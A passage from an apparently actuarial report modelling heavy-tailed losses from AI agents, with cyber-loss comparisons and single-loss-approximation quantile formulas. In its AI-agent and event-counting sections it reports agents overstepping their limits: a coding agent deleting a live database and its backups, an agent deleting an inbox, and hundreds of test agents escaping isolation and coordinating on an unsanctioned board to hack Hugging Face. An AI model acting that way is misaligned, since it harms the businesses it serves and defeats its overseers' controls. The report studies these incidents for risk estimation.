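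### Cyber losses

Losses from hacking, data breaches and failed computer systems are a closer comparison for AI agents, and their tails look at least as heavy. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used a commercial database that the company Advisen compiled from news reports, regulators and other sources. Their Hill estimates of the tail index were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. The database held 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but the estimates describe only the 3,792 events (fewer than 3%) that had both a known monetary loss and the company details the study needed.

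*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reaches a different result using complaints filed with the Gendarmerie Nationale, one of France's two national police forces. It finds that losses are heavy-tailed but have a finite mean. Both results may be right for their own data, since victims who go to the police are a different population from companies whose losses reach a commercial database. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) finds that the choice of estimator also strongly affects the tail index, and therefore the conclusion about whether insurers can cover cyber losses at all.

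It is also unclear whether these tails are getting heavier. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that they are getting heavier for breaches caused by hacking in the United States, and that a very heavy-tailed Pareto with an upper limit and a lognormal both fit those data well. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) combines three databases, corrects for events that come to light late, and finds that the number of malicious events grew exponentially over two decades. An earlier version of that paper found that the tail was getting heavier for the number of records breached but not for money lost, though both were heavy-tailed throughout.

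Concentration figures are easier to find than tail indices. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) studies 60,767 security incidents at one organisation and finds that the 100 largest, or 0.16%, took up 25% of the staff hours spent on responding. The largest 0.16% of losses would on average account for about 1% of the total under the example's exponential severity, 8% under the lognormal and 18% under the Pareto. The organisation's incidents were more concentrated than losses would be under any of the three, although the study measures concentration in staff hours rather than dollars.

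Insurance claims show a similar imbalance. In the first half of 2026, extortion made up 5.8% of claims but 73% of incurred losses in the portfolio described in cyber insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). The clients in these figures have average annual revenue of about $2 billion. The average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average other claim. Resilience warns that claims from this period are still developing and that their cost will rise.

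These shares alone do not establish a heavy tail. If extortion claims and other claims both had exponential severities, with one mean 44 times the other, the shares would be the same and the tail would still be light. Testing for a heavy tail requires the individual claim amounts, which the insurer does not publish.

One event can also change a year's losses in the same portfolio. Incidents at vendors (outside companies that supply software or services to Resilience's clients) caused 81.5% of incurred losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% in the first half of 2026. Their share of the number of claims fell much less, from 61.3% to 31.8%. Resilience attributes the fall in losses to the absence of a widespread event, not to lower exposure. In 2024, attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, interrupted many clients'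 business at once, with single claims in the tens of millions of dollars. A company that estimated its vendor risk from the 2026 figures alone would miss most of it.

### AI agents

There is no comparable record for AI agents. Cyber insurance is a young business, yet the broker Willis could draw on 5,500 claims made between 2013 and 2026, with about $1 billion in payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write that closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist". They therefore calculate the cost of an agent's actions from rules that combine how irreversible each action is with assumed values for the customer's assets. Experts audited 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295. The audit supports the rules as a reasonable way to price an action, but it can't show how often real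 losses reach a given size, because the severities come from scenarios.

Resilience reports no losses in the first half of 2026 from attacks specific to AI, including the misuse of agents. That is some evidence against frequent large losses among its clients, but many mishaps would not show up in its figures. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder. They may therefore not pay when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. Policies that do cover AI may have a low limit for it, such as $500,000 under a programme that covers $5 million for other losses. Claims data would then leave out some mishaps and cap the recorded size of others, which would hide the tail.

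The best-known case of this kind is the deletion of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This removed the company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The disruption lasted 30 hours.

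PocketOS's founder first said that three months of reservations were lost. The hosting company, Railway, then restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of speaking to him. None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for the loss. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery in its summary. An analyst working from that summary would assign the event a much higher cost than one who had read the later reports. The true cost also depended on Railway's extra backups, which the agent had no part in. Without them, the same deletion could have put PocketOS out of business.

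Two other cases have at least a rough loss amount, although neither involves an agent acting in a company's systems. Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements in its AI search feature. The company says these cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, but that figure does not come from a court ruling.

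*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues on insurance for AI agents, treats these two cases as steps in a trend. They describe "signs of thickening tails", with wrongful death suits in 2026 that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, but in their view the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, because companies are using AI for more consequential work and the systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. The newest models can also find and exploit unknown software flaws by themselves. Three providers also account for over 80% of deployments of the underlying models, so one defect could harm thousands of companies.

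They conclude cautiously that, without more effort to control the largest risks, the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed". In their summary they make the stronger claim that single points of failure create textbook conditions for such a distribution. Many of them work in the industry that would sell the cover. Trout, the corresponding author, is at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others are at the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Co-authors also come from universities and AI developers, and authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, according to the report. Insurers gain if companies think the risk is large enough to insure against, so insurers' view of the tail needs support from independent data.

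The cases are weak evidence for a changing tail. Under the example's Pareto severity, ten times as many incidents make the largest one about 4.6 times as large, even if the severity distribution stays the same. The step from a refund to a lawsuit over tens of millions is much bigger than that, but it compares a handful of cases that Trout and colleagues selected as illustrations. Dependence on three providers is a separate issue because it could make many losses happen together, which can produce a terrible year even if no single company's loss is extreme.

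A longer list of publicised cases would not yield a severity distribution either, because the chance that a loss becomes public probably rises with its size. If that chance is proportional to x^b over some range, losses with a true tail index of a will appear in public records with an index of a − b. Suppose a $1 million loss is ten times as likely to become public as a $10,000 loss, so b = 0.5. A true index of 1.5 would then appear as 1, and the analyst would wrongly infer an infinite mean. Secrecy can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since companies often conceal cyber losses to protect their reputation, as Malavasi and colleagues note.

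Some mishaps have no obvious dollar value. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li cites an agent called OpenClaw that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. He adds that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, which also makes it hard to decide what to count as part of the loss.

The case for heavy tails in agent losses therefore rests on analogy with banks and cyber incidents. The analogy is somewhat reasonable because an agent's mistake passes through the same databases, payment systems and contracts as an employee's mistake or an intruder's attack, and the cost depends largely on what those systems hold. It supports the assumption that a few events could dominate the total, but it isn't enough to estimate the tail index, because agent losses also depend on permissions. An agent with narrow permissions may be unable to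 cause a large loss, while one with broad permissions can do damage faster than anyone can step in.

A company could measure the tail from its own records, but it would take a long time. At 100 losses a year with the example's Pareto severity, fewer than three a year exceed $100,000. Reducing the standard error of the Hill estimate to 0.2 takes about 50 such losses, or 18 years of records. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so most of those records would describe systems that the company no longer used. Companies could collect enough losses sooner by pooling them, but the pooled data would have the same uncertainty as the banks' pooled data.

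## Calculating a one-in-a-thousand-year loss

Once a company has chosen a severity distribution, it can use the single-loss approximation to estimate its one-in-a-thousand-year loss in one line of arithmetic. The estimate is close to the true value for the example's Pareto severity, but it can be far too low even for a distribution that meets the theorem's conditions.

### The quantile formula

According to the approximation, P(S > q) is close to L × P(X > q). For a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, P(S > q) is p = 0.001, so q has to satisfy

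P(X > q) ≈ p/L

The one-in-a-thousand-year loss is therefore roughly the amount that a single loss exceeds with probability p/L. With 100 events a year, this probability is 1 in 100,000. The example company would need about 1,000 years of records to see one loss that large, so in practice q always comes from a fitted tail.

Böcker and Klüppelberg prove that this inversion is valid as p goes to zero, and they solve it for three common severities:

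| Severity | P(X > x) | Single-loss estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | (1 + x/c)^(−a) | c × [(L/p)^(1/a) − 1] |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | exp(μ + σz) |
| Weibull, with b below 1 | exp(−(x/c)^b) | c × [ln(L/p)]^(1/b) |

In the lognormal formula, z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p/L, which is 4.265 in the example.

For the example's Pareto severity, with c = $10,000 and a = 1.5, L/p is 100,000. Raising this to the power 2/3 gives 2,154, and subtracting 1 gives 2,153, so the estimate is $10,000 × 2,153, or about $21.5 million. That is more than ten times the expected annual loss.

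The Pareto formula also gives estimates for longer periods. The company expects L × t events over t years, so q grows roughly as t^(1/a). Over a decade, the total loss that the company has a 0.1% chance of exceeding is about $100 million, or 4.6 times the one-year figure. The square-root-of-time rule, which banks use for market risk, would multiply the one-year figure by only 3.2.

For a company without enough data, Böcker and Klüppelberg suggest starting from an expert's guess at the most likely size of the year's largest loss. With a Pareto tail, q is roughly that guess multiplied by

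((1 + 1/a)/p)^(1/a)

In the example, the most likely size is about $143,000 and the multiplier is 141, so the one-in-a-thousand-year loss is about $20 million. The multiplier rises to 524 at a = 1.2 and 2,000 at a = 1. A good guess at the year's largest loss is therefore of little use without a fairly accurate tail index.

### Adding the other losses

The $21.5 million estimate leaves out the year's other losses, which cost about $2 million. A huge loss therefore only has to exceed q minus that amount:

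P(S > q) ≈ L × P(X > q − Lm)

Solving for q adds the expected annual loss to the single-loss estimate:

q ≈ (single-loss estimate) + Lm

This is the mean correction. It raises the example's figure from $21.5 million to $23.5 million.

Böcker and Sprittulla (2006), in *Operational VAR: meaningful means*, proposed a correction of this kind for severities with a finite mean. They add (L − 1) × m, reasoning that one of the L expected losses is the huge one. In the example, this adds $1.98 million instead of $2 million.

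Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012), in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, review several derivations that lead to a more general correction:

(L + D − 1) × m

where D is the variance of the number of events divided by its mean. The factor L + D − 1 is the expected number of other losses in a year with a huge one. If the company always had exactly 100 events, D would be 0 and there would be 99 others. But a year with 120 events has 20% more chances of a huge loss than a year with 100, so years with a huge loss tend to be busy ones. For a Poisson count D is 1, and this effect exactly makes up for the loss that has already been set aside.

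Extra variation in the number of events (overdispersion) therefore affects only the correction term. Suppose the count has a variance of 1,000 instead of 100, which could happen if the agents' error rate changed a lot from year to year. D is then 10, and the correction becomes 109 × $20,000, or $2.18 million. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss rises from $23.5 million to $23.7 million, an increase of less than 1%.

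Overdispersion matters much more when severities are light-tailed, because an unusually high number of losses is then a main cause of a large annual total. With exponential severities and a negative binomial count, the same increase in variance would raise the one-in-a-thousand-year loss from $2.96 million to about $4.6 million.

### Four severities with the same mean

The table compares the estimates with the full model for four severities, keeping the example's event count and mean loss.

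| Severity | Single-loss estimate | With mean correction | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $0.23 million | $2.23 million | $2.96 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | $0.86 million | $2.86 million | about $3.3 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | $13.7 million | $15.7 million | about $15.8 million |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | $21.5 million | $23.5 million | about $23.5 million |

The last column comes from numerical calculations. For the exponential severity, an expansion around the normal distribution is accurate enough. The other three calculations split the losses at a threshold ($200,000 for the lognormal with σ = 1 and $2 million for the other two). They approximate the total of the smaller losses from its mean, variance and skewness, then work through the cases of zero, one, two and more larger losses.

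The exponential result is expected because the theorem doesn't apply to exponential losses. The result for the lognormal with σ = 1 is more troubling. This distribution is subexponential, yet the single-loss estimate of its one-in-a-thousand-year loss is $0.86 million, less than half the expected annual loss. A company that held only that much would run out of money in almost every year.

For this lognormal, a single loss above $3.3 million occurs about once in a million years, but the annual total passes that level about once in a thousand. In roughly six out of ten years when the total passes it, at least two losses exceed $200,000. The theorem guarantees that one loss will dominate at a high enough level, but it doesn't give that level. The single-loss estimate stays below the expected annual loss of $2 million until about the one-in-60,000-year level.

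Other subexponential severities have the same problem. A Weibull severity with b = 1/2 and c = $10,000 also has a mean of $20,000, and its single-loss estimate is $1.33 million. The lognormal with σ = 1.5 is a more moderate case, with a single-loss estimate of $3.9 million and a corrected estimate of $5.9 million.

The derivation of the correction assumes that it is much smaller than the single-loss estimate, so a relatively large correction is a warning sign. The correction is 9% of the estimate for the Pareto and 15% for the lognormal with σ = 2, but more than twice the estimate for the lognormal with σ = 1. In that last case, the company should calculate the full distribution instead.

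### How large the error is

The correction also gives the approximate error of the uncorrected formula. Matthias Degen worked this out for Pareto losses in slides for a banking forum. In Degen (2010), in *Diversification Benefits*, the relative error for a Poisson count and a tail index above 1 is approximately

−L^(1 − 1/a) × p^(1/a) / (1 − 1/a)

The minus sign means that the estimate is too low. With a = 1.5, L = 100 and p = 0.001, the error is about −14%, compared with about −9% for the example company. The errors differ because Degen's Pareto has no losses below its scale c, so its mean is 3c, whereas the example's Pareto starts at zero and has a mean of 2c. In both cases, the relative error is minus the expected annual loss divided by the single-loss estimate.

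The error shrinks as p becomes smaller and as the tail becomes heavier, because the largest loss then makes up more of the total. The error grows with the number of events. According to Degen, at least one "systemically important" bank was using the uncorrected formula to calculate its regulatory capital, although nobody had yet examined its accuracy in detail.

Degen later developed this analysis into an improved formula in *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations*. He describes the work as an analytical justification of Böcker and Sprittulla's largely empirical findings and warns against using such formulas naively.

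### When the mean is infinite

The mean correction can't work if the mean loss is infinite, and it is unreliable when the tail index is only slightly above 1. With c = $10,000 and a = 1.01, the mean loss is $1 million, so the correction for 100 events would be $100 million. Most of that mean comes from losses too large and rare to occur alongside the year's largest loss. Losses below the single-loss estimate of $892 million average only about $99,000, so 100 of them add about $10 million.

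For a tail index of 1 or less, the correction replaces the mean with a quantity that is always finite:

q ≈ Q + k × (L + D − 1) × ∫ P(X > s) ds, from s = 0 to Q

Here Q is the single-loss estimate. The constant k is 1 when a = 1, and for a below 1 it is

k = (1 − 1/a) × Γ(1 − a)² / (2Γ(1 − 2a))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. At a = 1/2 the constant is 0, and below that it is negative, so the uncorrected estimate is too high. Two errors work against each other here. L × P(X > x) leaves out the smaller losses, which makes it too low, but it also counts a year with two losses above x twice. For a below 1/2, the double counting is the larger error.

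Peters and colleagues give the same constant with their quantile formula, but one of their formulas for the tail probability uses a different constant for a below 1. That different constant can't be right, because it isn't zero at a = 1/2. The Lévy distribution has a tail index of 1/2 and provides an exact check. The sum of n Lévy losses has the same distribution as a single loss multiplied by n², so its quantiles have a simple formula. For 100 such losses, the relative error that Hernández and colleagues derive for the uncorrected estimate works out at about 1 in 2 million at the 99.9% level.

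When losses have an infinite mean, the correction hardly matters. At a = 0.7, the lowest of Moscadelli's estimates for banks, the example company's single-loss estimate would be about $139 billion and the correction about $0.24 billion. The formula is accurate for that model, but the model is hard to believe for a company with 100 mishaps a year and a median loss of about $17,000.

### Higher-order corrections

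Hernández and colleagues use one formula whether the mean loss is finite or infinite. They separate the year's largest loss from the others and start from the quantile of the largest loss. They then add a series of corrections for the other losses. These corrections use only averages over losses no larger than the starting value, and these averages are finite for any severity distribution.

For a Poisson count, the starting value Q₀ solves

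P(X > Q₀) = −ln(1 − p)/L

which is almost the same as the single-loss formula, because −ln(0.999) is 0.0010005. The first correction is

Q₁ = (L + ln(1 − p)) × E[X | X ≤ Q₀]

This is close to Lm when the mean is finite and Q₀ is large. The next correction mostly reflects the variation in the other losses. In a year when they cost $4 million, the huge loss can be smaller and still bring the total to q. Such a year raises the chance of reaching q by more than an unusually cheap year lowers it, because the tail curve is steeper at lower levels.

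For the example's Pareto severity, the starting value is $21.53 million. The first correction adds $1.94 million and the second adds $0.06 million. The total is $23.52 million, which is close to the full model's result.

The second correction is more useful for lighter tails, though not for tails as light as the exponential's. It brings the estimate for the lognormal with σ = 2 to $15.8 million. For the lognormal with σ = 1, it raises the estimate from about $2.9 million to $3.2 million, close to the full model's value of about $3.3 million. For the exponential, it gives $4.2 million, well above the full model's $2.96 million.

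In tests with sums of 100 lognormal losses at the 90% to 95% levels, Hernández and colleagues found that adding correction terms improved the estimates at first and then made them worse. Heavier tails and higher levels allowed more terms before the estimates worsened. In their other tests, Hernández and colleagues stopped at the third or fifth correction, and they concluded that the third is accurate enough for the 99% to 99.9% levels and commonly used severity distributions.

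### Expected shortfall

The one-in-a-thousand-year loss is only the threshold of the worst years. The expected shortfall is the average annual loss in the years that exceed it. If the severity has a power-law tail with a above 1, the expected shortfall at very high levels is approximately

a/(a − 1) × q

The paper by Peters and colleagues gives this as a first-order result. At a = 1.5 the multiplier is 3, so the example company's single-loss estimate of $21.5 million becomes $64.6 million. The other losses cost about $2 million however large the biggest loss is, so they should be added after the multiplication. This brings the corrected expected shortfall to about $66.6 million.

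The multiplier rises quickly as the tail index a approaches 1, from 6 at a = 1.2 to 11 at a = 1.1. When the mean loss is infinite, the expected shortfall is infinite too.

The lognormal with σ = 2 has a much smaller expected shortfall, about $25.5 million. The Pareto's one-in-a-thousand-year loss is only 1.5 times the lognormal's, but its expected shortfall is 2.6 times as large. The choice between the two tails therefore matters even more to a company estimating how bad its worst years could be than to one that only needs the threshold, and five years of records aren't enough to settle it.

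### Tests against simulation

Researchers have mostly tested these formulas against Monte Carlo simulations of yearly losses from the same model. These tests measure the formulas' error when the severity distribution is known exactly, so they leave out the error from estimating that distribution.

Estimating q by simulation takes many simulated years, because only one year in a thousand has a loss above q, and with the example's Pareto severity those losses vary enormously. A standard error of 1% takes roughly 4 million simulated years. Hernández and colleagues kept the simulation error below 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, which would take more than a billion simulated years in this example.

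Böcker and Klüppelberg published the first comparison of the formula with simulation, using Pareto losses and a Poisson count at confidence levels from 99.8% to 99.95%. The uncorrected formula was closer to the simulated values at a tail index of 1.1 than at 1.5, and they concluded that it should work very well for operational losses.

Degen chose a harder case, with a tail index of 2 and a fixed number of losses between 2 and 100. In a million simulations at levels from 99% upwards, the uncorrected formula gave estimates that were far too low for the larger numbers of losses. At the 99% level with 100 losses, for example, the formula gives 100 times the smallest possible loss, but the expected total is 200 times that amount. His second-order correction removed much of the gap.

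The two results differ because the largest loss dominates much sooner at a tail index of 1.1 than at 2, even though both tests use Pareto losses. A bank that tested the formula only on its most heavy-tailed business line could easily trust it too much on the others.

Hernández and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They used Poisson counts with a mean of 100, lognormal severities with different values of σ, and Pareto severities with finite and infinite means, at the 99% and 99.9% levels. Their third-order series was more accurate than the standard corrections, especially for tail indices near 1, where the mean correction breaks down. When they varied the expected count, the series was still accurate for lognormal severities with σ = 2 and 1,000 events a year.

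Two comparisons by other researchers broadly support the method. In *A simulation comparison of quantile approximation techniques for compound distributions*, De Jongh, de Wet and colleagues conclude that the second-order series is a viable alternative to Monte Carlo simulation. In *Calculate tail quantiles of compound distributions*, Abdymomunov, Curti and Kane compare the single-loss formula and the series with the fast Fourier transform, and find that the formula and the series are accurate only for tail quantiles of subexponential severities.

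Peters and colleagues report less encouraging results for lognormal severities. They compared the first-order and second-order formulas with simulation at levels from 70% to 99.95%, although neither formula is meant for the lower levels in that range. Accuracy depended strongly on σ, and the second-order formula usually did better than the first-order one above the 95% level.

They also tested the inverse Gaussian distribution, and there neither formula came close enough to the simulated values. They describe this severity as heavy-tailed, but its tail is essentially exponential. If an inverse Gaussian loss has mean m and shape parameter k, its density at high levels falls like

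x^(−3/2) × e^(−kx/(2m²))

The power of x makes the tail fall slightly faster than the exponential factor alone. The distribution is therefore not subexponential, so the theorem behind the single-loss approximation does not apply to it.

The failure can be worked out exactly. The sum of n independent inverse Gaussian losses is also inverse Gaussian, with mean nm and shape parameter n²k. Comparing its density with that of a single loss gives

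P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X > x) → n × e^((n − 1)k/m)

For a subexponential severity the limit would be n. Averaging over a Poisson count, the true tail probability at very high levels is larger than the single-loss estimate by a factor of

exp(L × (e^(k/m) − 1))

If k equals m, this factor is 5.6 with one event a year and about 4 × 10⁷⁴ with 100. If k is a thousandth of m, the factor is only 1.1 even with 100 events, because the severity behaves like a heavy-tailed one over a very wide range of losses before its exponential decay becomes important. This fits the finding by Peters and colleagues that the inverse Gaussian results were most sensitive to the expected number of events. Their test is good evidence against using the formula for severities with exponential tails, but it provides little evidence about the formula's accuracy for Pareto or lognormal losses.

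## Where the approximation fails: large volumes, bursts and capped losses

Even with the right severity distribution, the single-loss estimate can be far too low if a company has very many events a year or if one fault causes many errors at once. The estimate can be too high if something limits how much one event can cost.

### Large volumes

The theorem behind the approximation keeps the expected number of events fixed and raises the level. A company that deploys more agents raises the number of events instead, while its target stays at the one-in-a-thousand-year loss. With the example's Pareto severity, the single-loss estimate grows only as fast as a typical year's largest loss, so the expected annual loss eventually overtakes it:

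| Expected events a year | Single-loss estimate | Expected annual loss | Expected loss relative to estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $21.5 million | $2 million | 9% | $23.5 million |
| 10,000 | $464 million | $200 million | 43% | $664 million |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $20 billion | 200% | $30 billion |

At a million events, the uncorrected estimate is half the expected annual loss, so the company's losses would exceed it practically every year. Adding the expected loss solves the problem. This correction is larger than the estimate itself, which was a warning sign for the lognormal with σ = 1 but is harmless here.

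*Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) explains why by comparing a sum's excess over its expected value with its ordinary fluctuations. For n Pareto losses with a tail index a between 1 and 2, these fluctuations are of order c × n^(1/a), and a single loss accounts for nearly all of any excess far larger than that. The other n − 1 losses then look like an ordinary sample, as the mean correction assumes. At the one-in-a-thousand-year level (p = 0.001), the excess is about c × (n/p)^(1/a). This is p^(−1/a) times the ordinary fluctuations, or 100 times when a = 1.5, however large n is.

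In an extreme year with a million events, the company would have about $20 billion in ordinary losses, which it could budget for, and one loss of roughly $10 billion or more. That loss might be less than half of the total, but it would still be the reason the year was extreme.

The single-loss estimate divided by the number of events, L, scales as L^(1/a − 1), where a is the tail index. It therefore falls with volume when a is above 1, stays the same at a = 1, and rises when a is below 1. At a = 1.5, it falls from $215,000 at 100 events to $10,000 at a million. At a = 0.7, ten times as many events raise it by a factor of 2.7.

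When a is below 1, the typical total of the smaller losses grows as L^(1/a), at the same rate as the single-loss estimate. At a = 0.7, the correction for these losses is as negligible at a million events as at 100. The uncorrected formula therefore remains accurate at any volume, though a larger company faces a worse extreme year relative to its size.

A longer period has the same effect as a larger volume, since 1,000 events can come from one busy year or from ten years with 100 each. Böcker and Klüppelberg derive the rule that the estimate grows with time to the power 1/a for a fixed period as p goes to zero. The rule therefore leaves out more as the period lengthens. With the expected loss added, the example company's ten-year figure is about $120 million, which is 5.1 times the corrected one-year figure instead of the 4.6 times given by the rule.

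### When many losses replace the large one

If the tail index is above 2, the variance is finite, and a large enough volume can make even the excess a collective effect. Berger and colleagues start from a 1979 theorem by Nagaev. Under mild further conditions, the chance that n losses with standard deviation σ exceed their expected total by x is approximately

1 − Φ(x/(σ√n)) + n × P(X > x)

The part with Φ is the normal distribution's estimate of many losses all contributing a little. The last term is the chance of one huge loss. The huge loss takes over when the excess is near

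σ × √((a − 2) × n × ln n)

When a is exactly 2, the case that Berger and colleagues add to the theory, the variance can be infinite and the changeover comes slightly later, at a multiple of √(n × ln n × ln ln n). When a total is extreme and near the changeover, usually either one loss supplies almost the whole excess or no single loss supplies a noticeable part of it.

The next table applies the two-term formula to a Pareto severity with a = 3, a mean of $20,000 and a Poisson number of events. The results are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit.

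| Expected events a year | Excess at which one loss takes over | Frequency of a larger excess |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.0 million | 1 year in 90 |
| 10,000 | $14 million | 1 year in 2,200 |
| 1 million | $168 million | 1 year in 37,000 |

The one-in-a-thousand-year loss is well inside the range where one loss dominates when there are 100 events, but far outside it when there are a million. With a million events, the normal distribution gives an excess of about $124 million, three times the single-loss estimate of $40 million. The difference is small relative to a total of $20 billion, but an investigator looking for a single disaster behind such a year would probably not find one.

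A lognormal severity eventually reaches this point, but a Pareto with infinite variance never does. With σ = 1.5 and 10,000 events, the normal distribution gives an excess of $19 million at the one-in-a-thousand-year level, while the single-loss estimate is only $15.8 million. In these cases the company should use both terms of the formula or calculate the full distribution.

Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, find the changeover for subexponential losses in general. Above it, many small losses must be very unlikely to add up to the excess, and the tail must be flat enough that ordinary fluctuations in the other losses hardly affect the chance of a sufficiently large one. For power laws with finite variance, the first condition is stricter.

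Flatness is much harder to achieve for a Weibull severity with tail e^(−√(x/c)). If c = $10,000, the mean loss is $20,000. With 100 losses and an excess of $5 million, one standard deviation more in the other losses makes a sufficiently large loss about 2.7 times as likely. This effect disappears only when the excess is well above $5 million. With 10,000 losses, the effect is the same size at an excess of $500 million, so the excess needed for flatness grows in proportion to the number of losses. The one-in-a-thousand-year excess grows far more slowly, so a company with this severity can move outside the range where the formula works just by expanding.

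### A count with a heavy tail

So far the number of events has stayed close to its expected value. Peters and colleagues set out what happens when the count can be extreme too. Their theorem has four cases, in which b is the tail index of the count:

| Severity and count | P(S > x) at very high levels |
|---|---|
| Subexponential severity, and a count for which the mean of (1 + ε)^N is finite | L × P(X > x) |
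| Power-law severity, and a count with a finite mean and a lighter tail than the severity | L × P(X > x) |
| Power-law count with a finite mean, and a severity with a finite mean and a lighter tail than the count | m^b × P(N > x) |
| Power-law severity with a finite mean, and a count whose tail is k times the severity's | (L + k × m^a) × P(X > x) |

The expression m^b × P(N > x) is easier to read as P(N > x/m), which is the same at high levels. It is the chance that the year has enough losses of average size to add up to x. All four cases then follow one formula:

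P(S > x) ≈ L × P(X > x) + P(N > x/m)

The last term is negligible when the severity has a heavier tail than the count. When the count has the heavier tail, the single-loss term is negligible, and a terrible year consists of a huge number of ordinary losses. If the tails are comparable, a terrible year can come from either one huge loss or a huge number of ordinary ones.

A heavy-tailed event count can raise extreme annual losses far more than a negative binomial count, which has a light tail and barely changed the example company's estimate. Suppose the chance of more than n events in a year is (1 + n/20)^(−1.2), which again gives an average of about 100 events a year. Most years would be quieter than under the Poisson distribution, but a few would be far busier. With the same Pareto severity, the one-in-a-thousand-year loss rises from $23.5 million to about $130 million, most likely from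 more than 6,000 losses of ordinary size. The single-loss estimate would still be $21.5 million because it uses only the average count.

### One faulty update

For AI agents, the most likely source of such a count is a fault that many of them share. Suppose the example company has a 1% chance each year of installing a faulty update that causes 20,000 errors of $1,000 each before anyone notices. Each error costs a twentieth of the company's mean loss, but together they cost $20 million, ten times its usual annual loss.

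If the company counts every error as an independent event, its expected number of events rises from 100 to 300. None of the additional events can exceed $1,000, so the single-loss term doesn't change at high levels, and the mean correction rises by only $200,000. The company would then expect annual losses above $20 million about once in 750 years. Losses that large actually occur about once in 90 years, almost always because of the update.

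Counting the whole update as one event gives the right answer. The company then expects 0.01 such events a year, each costing $20 million, in addition to its usual 100 mishaps. The ordinary mishaps cost about $2 million in total, so a single loss above $18 million would push the year's losses above $20 million. The chance of such a loss is 0.13% from ordinary mishaps plus 1% from the update, or about 1.1%.

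The same method works for bursts of any size, as long as the bursts are independent. Let r be the expected number of bursts a year and Y the total cost of one burst. If Y is subexponential, the chance that bursts alone cost more than x in a year is close to r × P(Y > x), which is the single-loss approximation with bursts in place of errors.

This also explains the heavy-tailed count. If the number of errors in a burst, K, follows a power law with a finite mean, the year's number of errors is a sum that its largest burst dominates. At high levels,

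P(N > x/m) ≈ r × P(K > x/m)

When individual errors have a lighter tail than K, the right-hand side is close to r × P(Y > x). The many small losses in the bad year are together one large loss, recorded as separate errors.

Grouping each burst separately doesn't help if one burst makes another more likely, for example when an attempt to undo a faulty update damages a second system. The company then has to group the two bursts together. A heavy-tailed count could also come from conditions that last all year. There would then be no single fault to group by, and the term P(N > x/m) would still be necessary.

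Losses that arrive at different times can also be related. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (Höll and Barkai, 2021) studies a series in which each shock adds shrinking amounts to later losses. If a fraction r of a shock carries over to the next loss, r² to the one after, and so on, the total still has the same tail index, a. But over a long series, the total's tail is about (1 − r)^(−a) times that of the largest single loss.

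With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the factor is 2.8. Höll and Barkai tested their result on ten million simulated pairs of losses with a = 1.5 and a carry-over of 0.8. Their formula gives a factor of 1.7 for this case, and the two tails matched. Grouping removes the problem here too. A shock with a carry-over of one half eventually costs twice its initial amount, so the company should record the full amount as one event.

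### What counts as one event

This calculation should count losses by cause. Two losses belong to the same event if learning about one would change how many others the company expects, or how large it expects them to be. Companies' systems often record losses by another unit, such as the task, customer or agent.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, roughly 1,200 agents communicated there and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, so a log with one entry per participating agent would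 record this single attack as about 700 apparently independent events.

Suppose such an attack cost $7 million. If the example company recorded losses by agent, the attack would appear as 700 losses of $10,000, all below the company's mean loss. An estimate of the tail based on losses above $100,000 would exclude them all. The attack would probably be the largest loss in five years of data if the company recorded it as a single loss.

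Analysts can disagree even about the number of causes. Shivam reports that agents had already used the same internal software service to reach the internet in May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, and the agents then found another way to leave messages there. If both episodes had caused losses, an analyst could count them as one event because they involved the same service, or as two because the rebuild closed the original route. With so few large events, that choice could noticeably change their estimated frequency.

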